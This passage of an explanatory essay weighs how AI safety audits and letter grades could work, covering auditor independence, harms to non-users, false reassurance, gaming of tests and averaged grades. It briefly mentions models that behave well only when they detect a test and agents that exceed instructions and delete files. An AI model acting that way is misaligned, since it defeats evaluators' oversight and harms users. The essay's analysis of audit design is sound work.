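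A common fund is especially important because there are so few companies. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. Even an auditor that worked equally for all six signatories, and for nobody else, would get 17 per cent of its fees from each.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", like the board that has overseen American company auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Such a board could punish bad work, but companies would still choose their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no law that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Their remedy worked, but audited companies have good reason to resist it.

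### Why buyers may not pay for other people's safety

Customers have very little reason to pay for a safer AI model, because a dangerous one may harm people who have never used it. Diners, by contrast, have a selfish reason to look for a restaurant with an A grade, since a dirty kitchen can make them ill.

Suppose a safeguard costs $5 a year for each of a model's 100 million users and prevents an average of $2 billion of harm a year, spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people. The world as a whole gains, because the safeguard costs a quarter as much as the harm it prevents. But a user who pays $5 prevents $20 of harm and receives only a few billionths of a dollar of that benefit. If users consider only their own benefit, none of them will buy the safeguard, even if the label is clear and honest.

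The extra value that some buyers put on Energy Star suggests that some people will pay to protect others. Safety also overlaps with ordinary quality. An agent that exceeds its instructions might delete a customer's files long before it endangers anyone else, so a label for that fault would be useful to buyers. There is little such overlap for the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons.

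A better answer is to give the grade to a regulator or government buyer that can act for everyone. Pollution in Gujarat mostly harmed people who had no say in the audits. Once the audits were honest, they worked without shoppers having to prefer cloth from clean factories, because a regulator read them and could impose penalties. A government that buys AI can also take account of harm to all its citizens, which a single customer has no reason to do. The third-party problem is therefore a strong argument against relying on consumer labels to prevent catastrophes, but a much weaker one against ratings that regulators and large buyers use.

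### False reassurance and teaching to the test

A good grade may make people careless. If four of 20 models are dangerous and an audit catches three of them, one of the 17 models that pass is still dangerous. A customer who picks a model that passed has about a 6 per cent chance of getting a dangerous one, down from 20 per cent. But if people trust the pass enough to use these models for more than 3.4 times as many risky tasks, they will have more accidents than before.

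The issuer can limit this by making a narrower claim. "Tested for refusing weapons requests, November 2026" is less likely to mislead than "Safe AI". The issuer could also show on the mark how much access the auditor had, since a C based on public documents is weaker evidence than a C based on internal records. But many people will ignore the small print, so a seal with no visible limits would be a poor choice for a product whose dangers are still uncertain.

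Companies will also try to score well on whatever the issuer measures. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that a minimum standard can become a ceiling, as the Energy Star requirement did for refrigerators. When a test measures the danger directly, as with sugar in Chile, aiming for the limit can still reduce that danger. But most AI tests are proxies for rare events, so a developer can improve a model's score without reducing the risk. A model that recognises a test may also score better without being safer, even if nobody intended this.

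Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors choose their own measures and keep some tests private, and that companies promise not to train models on the tests. They also suggest planting distinctive text in the test material. If a later model reproduces the text, auditors know the material has leaked into its training data. These precautions would not expose a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, which is one reason to put evaluators inside companies.

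### Averages and uniformly bad grades

A single letter grade can hide the fact a buyer most needs. A company that earns an A for protecting children, an A for data security and an F for preventing help with biological weapons would average 2.7 on the American scale, a B-. Papakonstantinou and colleagues admire LEED, a rating for green buildings that lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. That is reasonable for a building, where saving water can partly offset poor insulation, but good parental controls do nothing to prevent a biological attack.

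An issuer could publish a separate grade for each kind of risk, much as Chile uses separate warnings for sugar and salt. If it also wanted an overall grade, it could cap that grade at the worst result for any catastrophic risk. The company in the example would then get an F, which would be more informative than a B-. This rule is harsh, and one faulty test could give a good company a failing grade, so it would need an appeals process.

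If harsh grading gives every company a bad grade, customers may conclude that there is no point in choosing between them, and voters may conclude that nothing can be done. It is unknown how often this happens with AI grades. Grading on a curve to prevent it would be a mistake, because the least dangerous company would get an A even if it was still too dangerous.

Fixed steps would be better, each with a clear requirement that companies could meet in a reasonable time. A government buyer could require the first step now and the next in two years, which would give companies with bad grades a reason to improve even if the public had lost interest. The first step could be as basic as publishing a safety framework, since some graded companies still had none in July 2026.
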